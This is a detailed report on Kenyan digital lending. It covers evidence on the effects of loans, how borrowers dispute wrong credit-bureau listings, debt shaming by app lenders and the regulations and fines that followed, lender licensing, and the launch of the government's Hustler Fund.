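Studies based on a cut-off describe people near it, who have just qualified and have low limits. The M-Shwari sample came from a band of scores that held 15 percent of new customers. In a separate sample of customers who joined a year later, people in that band borrowed an average of about KSh 3,200 in roughly 13 months, compared with about KSh 8,300 for all customers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* also warns that other borrowers might have fared differently.

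People near the cut-off borrowed about six times in eighteen months, but the sums were small. A customer with a limit of KSh 20,000 and loans from four apps is far above every lender's cut-off, so there is no similar person just below it to compare her with. The M-Shwari study also dates from before the apps spread widely, and 93 percent of the digital loans in its survey came from M-Shwari, so it can show the effect of getting a first digital lender but not a fifth.

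The lottery studies also don't measure the effects of heavy borrowing, because they test a first approval. The Nigerian trial varied the size of the first loan, but only up to about 35 dollars. To measure those effects, researchers would need a lender to raise or freeze credit limits at random among its established customers. They would also have to track what those customers owed elsewhere and find the ones who stopped paying.

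Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, which describes a trial with people 90 to 150 days late on digital loans, says that many default because of temporary shocks beyond their control. They then lose access to credit when they may need it most, so a sample of people who came back for another loan misses an important part of the harm.

### The critics and the lenders

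Kevin Donovan and Emma Park make the critics' case in *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019). As Björkegren and colleagues summarise it, the terms of digital loans are opaque and the loans can draw people deep into debt. The Malawian late fees strongly support the claim that the terms are opaque. So does the experience of Valentine Amondi, a trader in Homa Bay whom Zawya interviewed. She took out a 30-day loan of KSh 10,000 but received KSh 6,000, because the lender deducted its interest in advance. The article calls this a 40 percent charge, but she paid KSh 4,000 to borrow KSh 6,000, which is 67 percent.

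The evidence on perpetual debt is mixed. Nigerian applicants thought they had a 62 percent chance of borrowing from the lender again in the next 30 days, but only 42 percent did. American payday borrowers, by contrast, tend to underestimate how often they will return. Among M-Shwari borrowers near the cut-off, interest was only 1.2 percent of a year's consumption. But the Nigerian applicants and M-Shwari borrowers were all fairly new customers with small limits.

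Borrowers who never default can also be permanently in debt. If Achieng, the vegetable seller, borrows KSh 1,000 from M-Shwari every month and repays on time, she pays KSh 900 in fees over a year and still begins each month in debt. She gains if she uses the loan to buy stock that earns her more than the KSh 75 monthly fee. If she only uses it to replace the money she spent repaying last month's loan, she would be better off saving KSh 1,000 once. No study has measured how many borrowers are in each position.

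The lenders' reply rests mostly on the Tala study. In *The Power of Data* (High, 2025), Tala's vice-president of data science presents it as independent proof that the loans raise income and employment. Jung Koo Kang, a co-author of the study, said in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* (Ngugi, 2025) that lenders' usual cut-offs may be too conservative in emerging markets. The researchers also argued in Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?* that many borrowers had made meaningful gains. But they give stronger caveats than Tala does. Another co-author, Omri Even-Tov, told Zawya that the results came from one lender and might not hold for others, some of which he called predatory.

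Lenders can make a better argument from borrowers' own choices. In the Nigerian trial, 94 percent of those surveyed said they did not regret borrowing. The alternatives can also be expensive. In Malawi, savings groups charged over 20 percent for about two months and moneylenders about 36 percent. Kutchova charged 10 percent for 15 days, which was no cheaper per month, but its loans arrived at once and required no group meetings. Still, borrowers can be glad they took a loan even if they were overcharged, especially when the lender hides a fee.

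The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that digital loans ruined the typical new borrower. It gives modest support to the claim that they help people through bad weeks, and almost none to the claim that they raise incomes by a fifth. The claim that they trap heavy borrowers in debt remains untested. Regulators can act on hidden fees before that question is settled, because a borrower loses money to an undisclosed fee whether or not the loan helped her.

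## What could a borrower do about a wrong listing or score?

The rules require credit bureaus to correct a wrong listing within about six weeks of a borrower's request, normally at no charge. But the borrower first has to find out about the listing, reach a bureau and deal with the lender that made the mistake, which can cost her more than the debt. A low score or a refusal is harder to challenge, because there is usually no wrong entry to dispute and often no stated reason.

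Suppose a fraudster registers a phone line with the identity number of Achieng, the vegetable seller. He uses it to borrow KSh 1,200 from a licensed app lender and never repays. The lender may report the debt because it is above the KSh 1,000 minimum for reporting, and it lists Achieng as a defaulter.

### Finding out

Under the 2020 bureau regulations, published by Kenya Law, a lender can send its warning before a listing, and its confirmation afterwards, by registered post, email, hand delivery or a text to the borrower's registered number. The lender has met its duty once it sends the message to the last contact details it holds. If a fraudster borrowed in someone else's name, the text goes to the fraudster's phone, so the warning is least likely to reach the people with the best reason to dispute the debt.

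A borrower who does get the warning can tell the lender, even by phone, that the debt isn't hers, and the lender can't list her until it has answered. But the lender decides the objection itself, and only has to confirm to her that its record is right.

ogekalaw's *Mandatory Notice Prior to Negative Credit Listing Under Kenyan Law* (2025), a post on a legal blog, reads the regulations as making the lender prove that it served the notice. Lenders must keep records of these notices for seven years. A lender that skipped the notice risks a fine of up to KSh 1 million, but the regulations do not require the bureau to remove the listing for that reason alone.

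Achieng will probably find out about the error when another lender refuses her. If bureau data contributed to the refusal, that lender must tell her so, name the bureau, and explain that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute it. Without this notice she might not know where to start. Gwer and colleagues reported that only 30 percent of Kenyans in a 2019 national survey had heard of the credit bureaus.

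### Getting the report

Each bureau must give Achieng a free report at least once a year, and another if she asks within 30 days of a refusal notice. It has five working days to do so. According to Creditinfo's *Consumer Rights* page, however, the company gives the free copy only to people who visit in person with their original identity card, and charges a verification fee for online requests. The page cites a regulation number that does not match the 2020 rules, so the practice may have changed. If it hasn't, Achieng has to give up part of a day's sales and pay the fare to a bureau or one of its agents to get the free copy.

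A borrower may need to check reports from more than one bureau. In a 2018 audit by Gwer and colleagues, research assistants took and repaid about 40 digital loans, which could have produced some 120 entries across the three bureaus, but only 30 appeared. NIC Bank was the only bank that reported every loan to all three. Non-bank lenders had no duty to report at the time. Lenders must now report to every bureau, so the gaps should be smaller, but a borrower with a clean file at one bureau still can't be sure that the other two match it.

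The report has to name the lender behind each negative entry, so Achieng can see whom to complain to. She may not have heard of the lender before.

### Disputing the entry

She then writes to the bureau and identifies the entry she disputes. The table gives the latest date for each step, assuming that she files on the day she gets the report, everyone else uses all the time allowed, and five working days make a week.

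| Step | Time allowed | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Achieng asks for her report | | 0 |
| The bureau provides it, and she files a dispute | 5 working days | 7 |
| The bureau marks the entry as disputed and alerts the lender | 5 working days | 14 |
| The lender investigates and tells all the bureaus the result | 21 days | 35 |
| The bureaus update their files | 2 days | 37 |
| The bureau informs lenders that saw the wrong entry in the past year | 5 working days | 42 |

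She can also complain directly to the lender, which has 30 days to resolve the complaint. Six weeks may be acceptable to a mortgage applicant, but it is longer than the term of most loans Achieng might want.

The borrower's strongest protection is that a disputed entry must be removed if the lender does not finish its investigation within 21 days. For a debt of KSh 1,200, a lender may well decide that answering the dispute costs more than the record is worth.

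If the lender answers, it will probably check the entry against its own records. Those records show a loan to Achieng's identity number, paid out to a line registered in her name, so the lender may honestly conclude that the entry is correct. The phone company would hold any evidence that someone else registered the line. Bonface Wachira had the same problem when he sued Safaricom over app loans on a line he said was not his.

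A borrower who loses a dispute can have the bureau attach a statement of up to 100 words to her file. Metropol's *Dispute Forms* page also offers this. The statement could help if a loan officer reads the file, but it will almost certainly have no effect on a scorecard that adds up points.

Filing a dispute is free, but a bureau may charge for its investigation if the disputed information "turns out to be false". Read literally, the rule lets bureaus charge customers whose complaints were right. The drafters presumably meant to charge those whose complaints were unfounded, but even then, a borrower who is telling the truth but can't prove it could be charged.

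### Paying the debt instead, and how long the record stays

Achieng could pay the KSh 1,200. The bureau would then mark the debt as settled, but the default would stay on her file for five years, whereas a successful dispute would remove it.

A default stays on a borrower's record for five years from the day the debt is settled, so someone who defaults in 2024 and pays in 2028 carries the record until 2033. The five years do not begin when a lender writes off the loan. Sources that give seven years are probably repeating the rule for bankrupts, whose records stay for seven years after a court discharges them. As the regulations are worded, the record of a debt that is never settled does not expire, so an innocent person who refuses to pay could stay listed indefinitely unless she wins a dispute.

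### The clearance certificate

Many banks and employers have asked for a clearance certificate, in which a bureau confirms that a person has no outstanding listing. MicroSave reported a 22-dollar fee in 2019, which was about a fifth of an average household's monthly income and eleven times a two-dollar debt. Under the 2020 regulations, a person's first certificate is free, but a bureau can charge for later ones. The Central Bank has to approve any increase in the fee.

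Job applicants won this change. According to Kenya Law's *Bogongo v Cabinet Secretary National Treasury and Planning & another* (2023), graduates had petitioned the Senate about the cost of the clearances that public employers demanded, which came to more than KSh 6,000. Borrowers can use the free certificate too, since it is available for any purpose, but if Achieng has already used hers to apply for a job, she will have to pay for the next one.

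The Credit Information Sharing Association of Kenya, an industry body, pointed out during the consultation on the rules that banks should not need the certificate, because they can see the borrower's file. It wanted only employers and government agencies, which had no access to credit reports, to ask for certificates.

### Whether the rules are in force

All these rights depend on regulations whose legal status is unsettled. In August 2023 the High Court declared the 2020 regulations void because the government had sent them to parliament late. The petitioner had objected to the free certificate, but the judge found nothing wrong with it.

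The Central Bank appealed, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeal suspended that declaration until it decides the case (Kenya Law, *Central Bank of Kenya v Bogongo & another*, 2024). It reasoned that the 2020 rules had replaced the 2013 rules, so striking down the 2020 rules would leave the bureaus with none. Two years later, another High Court judge dismissed a challenge to the 2020 rules because they were "of no legal effect whatsoever" unless the Court of Appeal revived them, according to Muthoni (*Why court has quashed bid to block law on blacklisting loan defaulters*, 2026).

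His remark is hard to reconcile with the suspension. The Court of Appeal is the higher court, so the deadlines probably apply for now, and Metropol still cites the 2020 rules on its disputes page. But a lender facing a fine could argue that they don't apply. If the Court of Appeal ultimately upholds the 2023 ruling, the free report, the 21-day limit and the KSh 1,000 floor will lose their legal basis until the government makes new rules.

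### Regulators and courts

A borrower who is unhappy with the result can take the dispute to the Central Bank. The bank can bar a lender from reporting to the bureaus if the lender negligently sends them wrong data. This penalty is severe but awkward to use, because barring a large lender would stop its reliable customers from building a credit record.

Before the Central Bank began licensing app lenders, the Competition Authority handled some consumer problems with them. Gwer and colleagues thought that the Authority's responsibility for the whole economy limited what it could do. The Central Bank's 2022 rules now cover licensed lenders. The Central Bank's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) describes draft regulations that would replace those rules and add stronger consumer safeguards and an enforceable code of conduct.

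The Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people a right to have false or misleading personal data corrected. They can complain to the Data Commissioner, who has 90 days to investigate and can order compensation. The High Court upheld awards of KSh 300,000 to each of three people, according to MZIZI Africa's case summary, *Credit Watch Investment Limited v Mbugua & 2 others* (2024). Each award was 250 times Achieng's supposed debt. The company had used their data without consent to recover debts, so the case does not show whether a wrong listing would lead to a similar award.

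The courts are slow and suit people with more at stake. In Kenya Law's *Narima Capital Company Limited v Credit Bank Limited* (2023), a company sued for defamation in January 2018 after another bank refused it an overdraft because of a listing. The judgment came in December 2023. A bank customer who brought a similar claim in 2012 waited until 2016 for judgment, according to Kenya Law's *Jamlick Gichuhi Mwangi v Kenya Commercial Bank Ltd & another* (2016). The regulations also protect lenders and bureaus that share data in good faith, although people can still sue over disclosures that break the rules.

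### A low score or a refusal

Now suppose Achieng has no listing, and a lender refuses her because she rarely uses M-Pesa. A right to correct errors doesn't help her, because every fact in her record is true.

A borrower's rights after a refusal depend on who refused her. A bank, microfinance bank or savings cooperative must give its reasons in writing at once, and it faces a fine of KSh 2 million if it refuses someone solely because of a bureau score. App lenders have no such duty under the bureau regulations. They must tell her if bureau data counted against her, but not if the refusal was based on her phone data. She can also ask a bureau for her score and a description of how the bureau calculated it, but this does not explain a lender's own score.

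Even for banks, the duty may not fit phone loans well. A customer who checks her limit and sees zero has not clearly applied for a loan, so a bank could argue that it has not declined one.

The Data Protection Act fits her case better. Section 35 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Most lenders could rely on the contract or consent exemption.

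The section also requires a lender to notify a borrower in writing when it has made an automated decision about her. She can then ask it to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not purely automated, and it must take account of any relevant information she supplies. The general regulations of 2021 add that lenders must give meaningful information about the logic involved, work to prevent errors and bias, and let people obtain human intervention and give their side.

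Achieng could use this to show a person her sales notebook. But the Act sets no deadline for the new decision, only a "reasonable" time. A lender might also claim that refusing a loan of KSh 300 doesn't significantly affect anyone, or that the decision was not solely automated because an employee glanced at the score. The Credit Watch case did not involve section 35, and no Kenyan ruling on a borrower's challenge to a credit score appears to have settled either point.

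In September 2026 Kevin Mutiso, the head of the lenders' association, asked in an allAfrica article for new rules, within a year, that would give borrowers clear reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct their data and human review on request. Much of this has been in Kenyan law since 2019 and 2021, so his request is indirect evidence that lenders do not treat these rights as settled practice.

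Human review is expensive for tiny loans. At 7.5 percent, a KSh 300 loan earns a fee of KSh 22.50. If a reviewer costs the lender KSh 350 an hour, a 15-minute review costs about KSh 88, nearly four times the fee. A lender could afford this only if few people asked for a review, or if the customers it won back went on to borrow many times.

Lenders' own terms have not made up for the gaps in the law. Gwer and colleagues read lenders' privacy terms and found that very few gave customers any right to see and use their own data. One lender, Stawika, let them correct errors. Branch's terms required customers to cover any losses that arose from Branch's reliance on their data. These terms date from before or around the time the Act was passed, and a court might not enforce such a clause now, but a borrower who read it could easily believe that she had no claim.

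### Why few people appeal

A dispute is worth the trouble if

p × B > C

where p is the chance of winning, B is what a corrected record is worth to the borrower, and C is what the dispute costs her. Suppose Achieng needs two trips to the bureau, each costing KSh 800 in fares and lost sales, and has an even chance of success. C is then KSh 1,600, so a clean record has to be worth more than KSh 3,200 to her. If each loan she could get with it would leave her KSh 100 better off, she would need more than 32 loans to justify the effort. Paying the fraudster's debt costs KSh 1,200, and doing nothing costs nothing today.

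Suppose 10,000 people each paid KSh 1,200 that they did not owe. Together they would lose KSh 12 million, but none of them might find it worthwhile to contest the debt. Someone whose mortgage depends on a clean file will dispute the same entry immediately. Lenders will therefore hear mainly from richer customers, even if most of the errors affect poorer ones.

Better complaint channels would lower C. MicroSave recommended that lenders make these channels easier to find and offer at least one staffed by a person, because rural customers found it hard to complain through social media.

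### What lenders do not learn

MicroSave found 213,642 wrong listings in three years of records from 14 lenders, an average of about 5,100 a year for each lender. If 2 percent of the people affected had complained, the average lender would have received about 100 complaints a year. A manager who used complaints to measure accuracy would have counted only about one in fifty of the wrong listings.

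Some of the other signals are misleading. If Achieng pays a debt she does not owe, the lender's records show that she paid after it listed her, which looks like proof that the listing was right. A model trained on those records would learn to predict that people like her repay late. If the lender ignores her dispute until the 21 days run out, she gets her correction, but the lender never finds out what went wrong.

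App-store reviews are a cheaper way to complain, but Gwer and colleagues found lenders offering cash or higher loan limits for positive ones.

The errors that MicroSave counted could have been found without any complaints, because the lenders' own figures showed that the loans did not qualify. MicroSave recommended that lenders check each loan's status, balance and days overdue before reporting it, and pay a penalty if they didn't. These checks would catch a listing with nothing owed, but not Achieng's, because the fraudster's loan really is unpaid. To estimate how common such errors are, a lender could investigate a few hundred random listings. It would have to reach people through their identity records, since the phone number on file may belong to the fraudster.

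Appeals against refusals could give a lender repayment data on people it had refused, if a reviewer overturned some refusals and the lender made those loans. People who appeal are probably more confident of repaying than those who don't, so the data would not represent everyone the lender refused, but it could still reveal groups that the model scored too low.

Kenya made its largest corrections in bulk. In 2020 the Central Bank removed small listings, which cleared many wrong entries without anyone having to file a dispute. The removal also cleared the correct ones, and lenders did not have to identify which entries were wrong.

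## How did lenders use phone data to collect debts, and what stopped them?

Some app lenders kept the contact lists that borrowers had let them read at sign-up, and called or texted the people on them when a loan fell overdue. From 2021, Kenya's parliament, its central bank, its data protection commissioner and Google acted against this. Lenders seem to take whole phonebooks less often since then, but in 2025 and 2026 the commissioner was still ruling against lenders for chasing people who owed them nothing.

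### From a permission to a phone call

Many lending apps asked for access to the borrower's contacts as well as her text messages, which Android grants only if the phone's owner agrees. A borrower who agreed gave the lender the name and number of everyone saved on her phone, without those people's consent. The lender could use the list to score her application, and still had it if she fell behind. Collectors could then tell whom to call from entries such as "Mum" or "Boss".

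Shaming was cheap compared with any legal way to recover a tiny loan. In an invented example, a borrower owes KSh 2,000 and the lender texts 50 of her contacts at KSh 1 each. If the messages raise her chance of paying by only five percentage points, the lender spends KSh 50 and can expect to recover KSh 100 more. A lender would never sue over KSh 2,000, but it might send these messages even if they seldom worked. It did not have to pay for the harm to the borrower and her contacts.

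Unregulated lenders may also have had fewer alternatives to debt shaming after 2020, when they were banned from reporting borrowers to the credit bureaus. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenyan newspapers were already describing the practice in 2019.

### Who did it

The best-documented case is Whitepath, which ran the Instarcash and Zuricash apps. Techweez (2023) reported that the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had received nearly 150 complaints that Whitepath's apps took customers' contacts and that its staff harassed customers and those contacts. The Central Bank had not licensed the company. In April 2023 the commissioner fined it KSh 5 million, which ALN, an alliance of African law firms, described as the highest penalty under the Data Protection Act.

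Four more people complained about Whitepath that June and July. According to MZIZI Africa, the commissioner found in September 2023 that the company had sent these people threatening messages after taking their details from its customers' phones. They complained after the fine, but the company may have sent some of the messages before it.

Mulla Pride, which ran KeCredit and Faircash, got names and numbers from third parties and used them for threatening calls and messages. The Star (2023) reported that the commissioner fined the company KSh 2,975,000.

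Kim and Duvendack (2025) interviewed 30 digital borrowers in Nairobi's informal settlements for *Fintech for the poor?*, and almost half said they had felt harassed by daily calls and messages when they struggled to repay. One woman thought the lender was trying to stop her from sleeping. Collectors also called borrowers' friends, acquaintances and relatives, including a husband and a younger brother. They told one man that the police would arrest him, and another borrower went into hiding after they threatened to stalk him until he paid.

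Nobody has counted how many lenders did this. Kim and Duvendack found their interviewees through other interviewees, so "almost half" does not apply to borrowers in general, and many of the calls went to the borrower herself. Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing* reported that digital finance companies accounted for a third of the commissioner's rulings in 2024, but that share includes rulings on unwanted advertising. The published debt-collection rulings name fewer than ten lenders in a market of several hundred. The true number is probably higher, since the commissioner mostly hears about lenders whose targets know how to complain. Banks that lend through Safaricom had less need for borrowers' phone contacts, because they could take repayment from a customer's savings and report her to a credit bureau.

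### The 2021 Act and the 2022 regulations

Until the end of 2021, no regulator licensed lenders that took no deposits. The Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act 2021 made the Central Bank responsible for licensing them. The president signed it on 7 December and it took effect later that month, according to ENSafrica's *Digital lending and providing now regulated in Kenya*. The regulations followed in March 2022. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Publication of Regulations for Digital Credit Providers and Commencement of their Supervision* (2022) describes them as a response to public concern about predatory lending by phone.

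In the Digital Credit Providers Regulations, the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) banned specific ways of collecting debts. Lenders and their agents may not:

- threaten a person or harm her reputation to make her pay
- send obscene messages to her or her contacts to shame her
- read her contact list or phone records in order to message people about a late loan
- post her personal information online to shame her
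- make "unauthorized or unsolicited" calls or messages to her contacts.

A general clause bans any other conduct that harasses, oppresses or abuses anyone during debt collection. The Central Bank can suspend or revoke the licence of a lender that breaks these rules.

The regulations did not completely ban apps from reading contact lists. They allow a lender to collect whatever information it reasonably needs for "credit appraisal, approval, disbursement and collection". A lender could therefore say that its app read contacts to score applicants, and a regulator would have to show that the lender also used them to chase debts.

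Google largely removed that problem at the end of May 2023, when it barred personal-loan apps in its Play Store from reading users' contacts for any reason. In Kenya it also began to list only lenders that had a licence or had applied for one. Google can enforce the contacts ban automatically because apps must declare which permissions they want. But the ban doesn't cover apps that customers install from a link, or phone numbers that lenders already hold. It also still let apps read text messages, so lenders could go on using them for scoring.

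The regulations changed how lenders organised collection. Nation's *Mobile lenders ditch debt collectors to escape sting of debt-shaming law* reported that all the major digital lenders had ended their contracts with outside debt collectors, which had once received up to 70 percent of their business from digital loans. The lenders wanted to control what collectors said because the rules make lenders responsible for their agents' conduct. This is good evidence that the large lenders took the rules seriously, but it does not show that their own staff treated borrowers more gently, and smaller lenders may have behaved differently.

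### What the commissioner's penalties did

Most later cases involve people whom someone had named as a guarantor or linked to a loan. TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (March 2025) reported that Whitepath had listed a man as a guarantor without his consent and called him about the debt when the borrower defaulted. Chapeo Capital, which trades as ZK Pesa, did much the same, relying on another man's unverified claim. According to MZIZI Africa, the commissioner ordered the company to pay compensation and recommended prosecuting a second party, apparently the man who had supplied the name.

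Murimi (2024), in *Digital lender fined KES 500,000 for unlawful contact in loan recovery dispute*, describes a similar order against Zerox Technology, which had pursued a woman over someone else's loan. MZIZI Africa reports that Bestcash, trading as Zuri Cash, called a woman incessantly although she had not guaranteed any loan.

The most recent ruling shows that a lender may risk little by staying silent. In ODPC's *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026), a man received demands for a loan he said he had never taken. He called the company, which answered rudely and kept sending messages. In December 2025 he complained to the commissioner and asked for compensation. The company ignored the commissioner's letter, so nobody learned how it had got his number. In March 2026 the commissioner found it liable and issued an enforcement notice, but awarded him no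 money. Bestcash, however, had to pay KSh 200,000 in a case where it also failed to respond.

| Ruling | Lender | Sum (KSh) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Whitepath | 5,000,000 | ALN |
| September 2023 | Mulla Pride | 2,975,000 | The Star |
| September 2024 | Zerox Technology | 500,000 | Murimi |
| March 2025 | Whitepath | 250,000 | TechCabal |
| 2025 | Chapeo Capital | 250,000 | MZIZI Africa |
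| August 2025 | Bestcash | 200,000 | MZIZI Africa |
| March 2026 | Payablu Credit (TumaCash) | none | ODPC |

The sums have fallen, but this doesn't mean the commissioner has become more lenient. The first Whitepath fine covered nearly 150 complaints, or about KSh 33,000 each, whereas each later order concerned one person. The change in the kind of case may matter more. The 2023 rulings were about contact details that companies had harvested or got from third parties, while most of the later ones are about a single wrong number or an unwilling guarantor. We would expect this shift if Google's ban and the regulations had stopped lenders from accessing borrowers' phone contacts, though seven rulings are too few to prove it.

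Lenders have also failed to overturn penalties in court. Business Daily reported in late 2025 that the High Court had rejected Mulla Pride's challenge to its fine. Three months later, the court upheld a KSh 2.6 million penalty against another lender, Ceres Tech, over unsolicited promotional messages and calls to three people.

Whether such sums deter lenders depends on how often victims complain. In the invented example above, shaming earned the lender KSh 50 per overdue loan, so an award of KSh 250,000 would cancel the gain from 5,000 such loans. Shaming would still be profitable if fewer than one overdue loan in 5,000 led to an award. Olage (2026), in *Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches*, put the commissioner's compensation orders for 2025 at more than KSh 30 million across all sectors. Even if lenders had paid all of it, KSh 30 million would be about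 0.03 percent of what borrowers owed licensed non-bank lenders at the end of that year.

Losing a licence would cost a lender far more, since licensed lenders had an average of about KSh 650 million each on loan in August 2026. But only the Central Bank, not the commissioner, can revoke a lending licence. Mwanaspoti's *Digital lenders risk CBK purge on rising breaches* reported that the bank had "remained mum" while the commissioner fined several lenders, some more than once.

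### How licensing has gone

When the commissioner first fined Whitepath in April 2023, the Central Bank had licensed 32 digital lenders. By the end of September 2026 it had licensed 281. In July, allAfrica reported more than 800 applications since March 2022, and on 1 October Capital FM reported more than 900.

Fewer than a third of applicants have a licence after four and a half years. The Central Bank granted 86 licences in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate it would need more than five years to get through the other 600 or so, even if nobody else applied. The queue is probably shorter than that, because some applicants will have given up. The Central Bank blames much of the delay on missing documents, and has said its reviews focus on applicants' business models, consumer protection and the fitness of their owners and managers.

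The Central Bank has let existing lenders keep operating while it considers their applications, so that its slowness doesn't shut down hundreds of businesses. As a result, a borrower who can't find an app on the published list of licensed lenders can't tell whether it is waiting for a licence or breaking the law.

Unlicensed apps remain a concern. In July 2026 the Central Bank asked the public to report them (Kamau, 2026, *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*). Capital FM's report on the September licences again mentioned a channel for doing so. Some unlicensed "lenders" never lend. One of Kim and Duvendack's interviewees paid a KSh 300 fee to get a cheap 30-day loan, and then nobody answered the phone.

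### Extending the law beyond digital lenders

The word "digital" in the 2021 Act made its scope unclear. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the law was meant to cover every lender that took no deposits and had no other regulator, but that this confused the industry and the public. A company that lent from an office could argue that it was not digital.

Parliament replaced the word with "non-deposit-taking" in the Business Laws (Amendment) Act 2024, which the president signed on 11 December 2024, as Money254's *All Microfinance Institutions to be Regulated by CBK in Newly Passed Law* reported. The wider definition covers asset finance, buy-now-pay-later, pay-as-you-go sales, credit guarantees and lending between individuals, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Banking and Finance Amendments introduced by the Business Laws (Amendment) Act*.

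The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) then drafted regulations to match. Companies with more than KSh 20 million in capital would need a full licence, while smaller ones could register with less paperwork. The draft keeps the ban on using contact lists and adds bans on calling anyone at "odd hours" and on seizing a borrower's essential belongings. It would also ban registration fees for applicants, which would make the KSh 300 trick easier to recognise. The Central Bank could order refunds of undisclosed charges, and lenders would have to give reasons for refusing a loan.

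These rules were still not in force when the Central Bank issued its impact statement in May 2026. The 2022 regulations will lapse when the new rules are published. The statement is a poor guide to what the new rules will cost or achieve. According to its cost-benefit section, they will affect only banks that break the Banking Act and will not affect the public. But the August 2025 draft does not apply to banks, and one of its main purposes is to protect the public. The section reads as if it had been copied from an assessment of different rules.

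### Does the law protect borrowers?

Kim and Duvendack conclude that the 2021 reform was a good start but left borrowers exposed to verbal harassment, high prices and weak complaint systems. Their interviews seem to come from Kim's doctoral research, which she completed in 2022. If so, they describe borrowing before the rules had time to work, so the study shows which problems the law needed to solve but not whether it solved them.

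They also quote clauses that differ from the regulations as published, apparently from an earlier draft, so some of their criticisms apply less to the final version. They argue that the rules deal mainly with physical threats, but the final text also covers damage to reputation, online shaming and harassment in general. They want a clause that makes lenders tell customers how to complain, and the regulations already contain one. Still, only a fifth of their interviewees would formally contact a lender about a technical problem, so the clause may have little effect in practice.

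Lenders can try to get around the ban on calling contacts by asking new customers to type in relatives' names and numbers, then claiming that the customer authorised the calls. The ban's final wording makes this harder because it covers calls that are unauthorised *or* unsolicited, and a call to a brother who never asked for one is unsolicited. The guarantor rulings against Whitepath and Chapeo Capital support a similar limit under data protection law, since a borrower can agree to the use of her own data but cannot agree on her brother's behalf.

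The study is right that the regulations set no limit on what a lender charges at the start. They limit only what it can recover once a loan is late: the principal still owed, interest up to that same amount, and reasonable collection costs. A borrower who defaults on KSh 1,000 therefore owes at most KSh 2,000 plus collection costs. This stops a small debt from growing for years, but it doesn't help borrowers who pay a high fee on time every month.

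Kim and Duvendack report that some lenders admitted to sending relatives threatening messages but thought harsher collection was justified because defaults had surged. They also report that no fintech lender agreed to an interview, so it isn't clear who said this. Lenders had also warned that regulation would keep out new competitors, but licences and lending have grown since then, which gives that warning little support.

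### The lenders that the law left out

Political economists made a broader criticism in 2025, arguing that the reform left out the lenders that matter most. The 2022 regulations exempt institutions licensed under the Banking Act, including the banks behind M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza. Even by the rough estimate given earlier, non-bank lenders accounted for only about a third of the money lent in 2025.

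The critics found no sign that banks or Safaricom lobbied for this, whereas the app lenders did lobby and got parliament to drop a proposed capital requirement. The critics argue that officials had little wish to disturb Safaricom and the banks because the state depends on them for tax revenue and on M-Pesa for paying out benefits. Ministers and newspapers also blamed the problem on "rogue" and often foreign apps, which made a law aimed only at those apps look sufficient. When the government did want cheaper loans from the big lenders, it relied on persuasion. Safaricom and its partner banks halved Fuliza's daily charge on small overdrafts shortly after the 2022 election.

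How far this criticism holds depends on the harm. For debt shaming, parliament targeted the right companies, because the documented cases involve non-bank lenders. The Data Protection Act also covers everyone, including lenders outside the digital lenders' regime. According to Mwanaspoti, the commissioner ordered one such lender, the microfinance company Platinum Credit, to pay a man KSh 400,000 for marketing a loan to him without his consent.

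The critics have a much stronger case on price and credit listings. Banks had reported most of the 4.2 million people whom the 2022 repair scheme was meant to help, and M-Shwari's fee would not break any rule in the regulations. The Central Bank answers that it already supervises banks, and the repair scheme shows that it can give them orders without a new law. But bank supervisors are mainly concerned with whether a bank is sound, and a sound bank can still charge its customers 90 percent a year.

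The consumer protection framework that regulators drafted in March 2026 would partly address the criticism, since its affordability checks would also apply to banks. The lenders' association offered its own answer in late 2025, when its chair, Kevin Mutiso, told Business Daily that it was building a complaints portal, due by June 2026, where lenders and their regulator would both see every complaint. If the portal works as he described, the Central Bank will no longer have to wait for the data commissioner's rulings to find out which lenders are harassing people.

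## What happened when the government lent without reporting defaulters?

On 30 November 2022 the Kenyan government launched the Hustler Fund, which lent by phone to almost any adult who asked. It used looser scoring than the banks and made no reports to the credit bureaus. Seven months later, borrowers had not repaid about a third of the money. Strict scoring and the threat of being reported to a credit bureau may be what make people repay, but the fund differed from commercial lenders in too many other ways for this result to prove it.

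### A loan of KSh 500

In his 2022 election campaign, William Ruto promised the fund to "hustlers", the low-income traders and workers whom banks usually turn away. It started with a planned KSh 50 billion, according to *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a report by the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a civil-society group that wants the government to scrap the fund. The banks KCB and Family Bank handled the money, and the phone companies Safaricom, Airtel and Telkom paid out the loans. Applicants needed an identity card, a mobile-money account and a SIM card they had used for more than 30 days. In 2025 Susan Mang'eni, the senior official responsible, put the number of borrowers at 26 million.

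New borrowers could get KSh 500 for 14 days, and limits could rise to KSh 50,000. Interest was 8 percent a year, or 9.5 percent once the loan was late. At 8 percent, interest on KSh 500 is about KSh 1.50 for two weeks, while M-Shwari would charge KSh 37.50 for a month.

The loan looked less cheap when it arrived, because the fund put 5 percent of it into savings. If Achieng, the vegetable seller, borrowed KSh 500, she would receive KSh 475 and owe about KSh 501.50 two weeks later, which is 5.6 percent more than she received. She could withdraw KSh 7.50 of her savings after a year, and the other KSh 17.50 would stay in a pension until she retired.

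The fund could not have covered its costs even if everyone had repaid. KHRC put the government's borrowing cost at 8.2 percent a year and running costs at 3 percent, which together exceed the interest borrowers paid.

### How the scoring differed

An engineering manager at a phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing scores excluded most of the population, and that some people qualified for only KSh 100. The new scoring model therefore ignored betting and how much money passed through a customer's account, both of which commercial lenders took seriously. He said the president himself had announced that the fund would not list defaulters. In his view, the companies involved treated the fund "as a political promise, not as a business decision".

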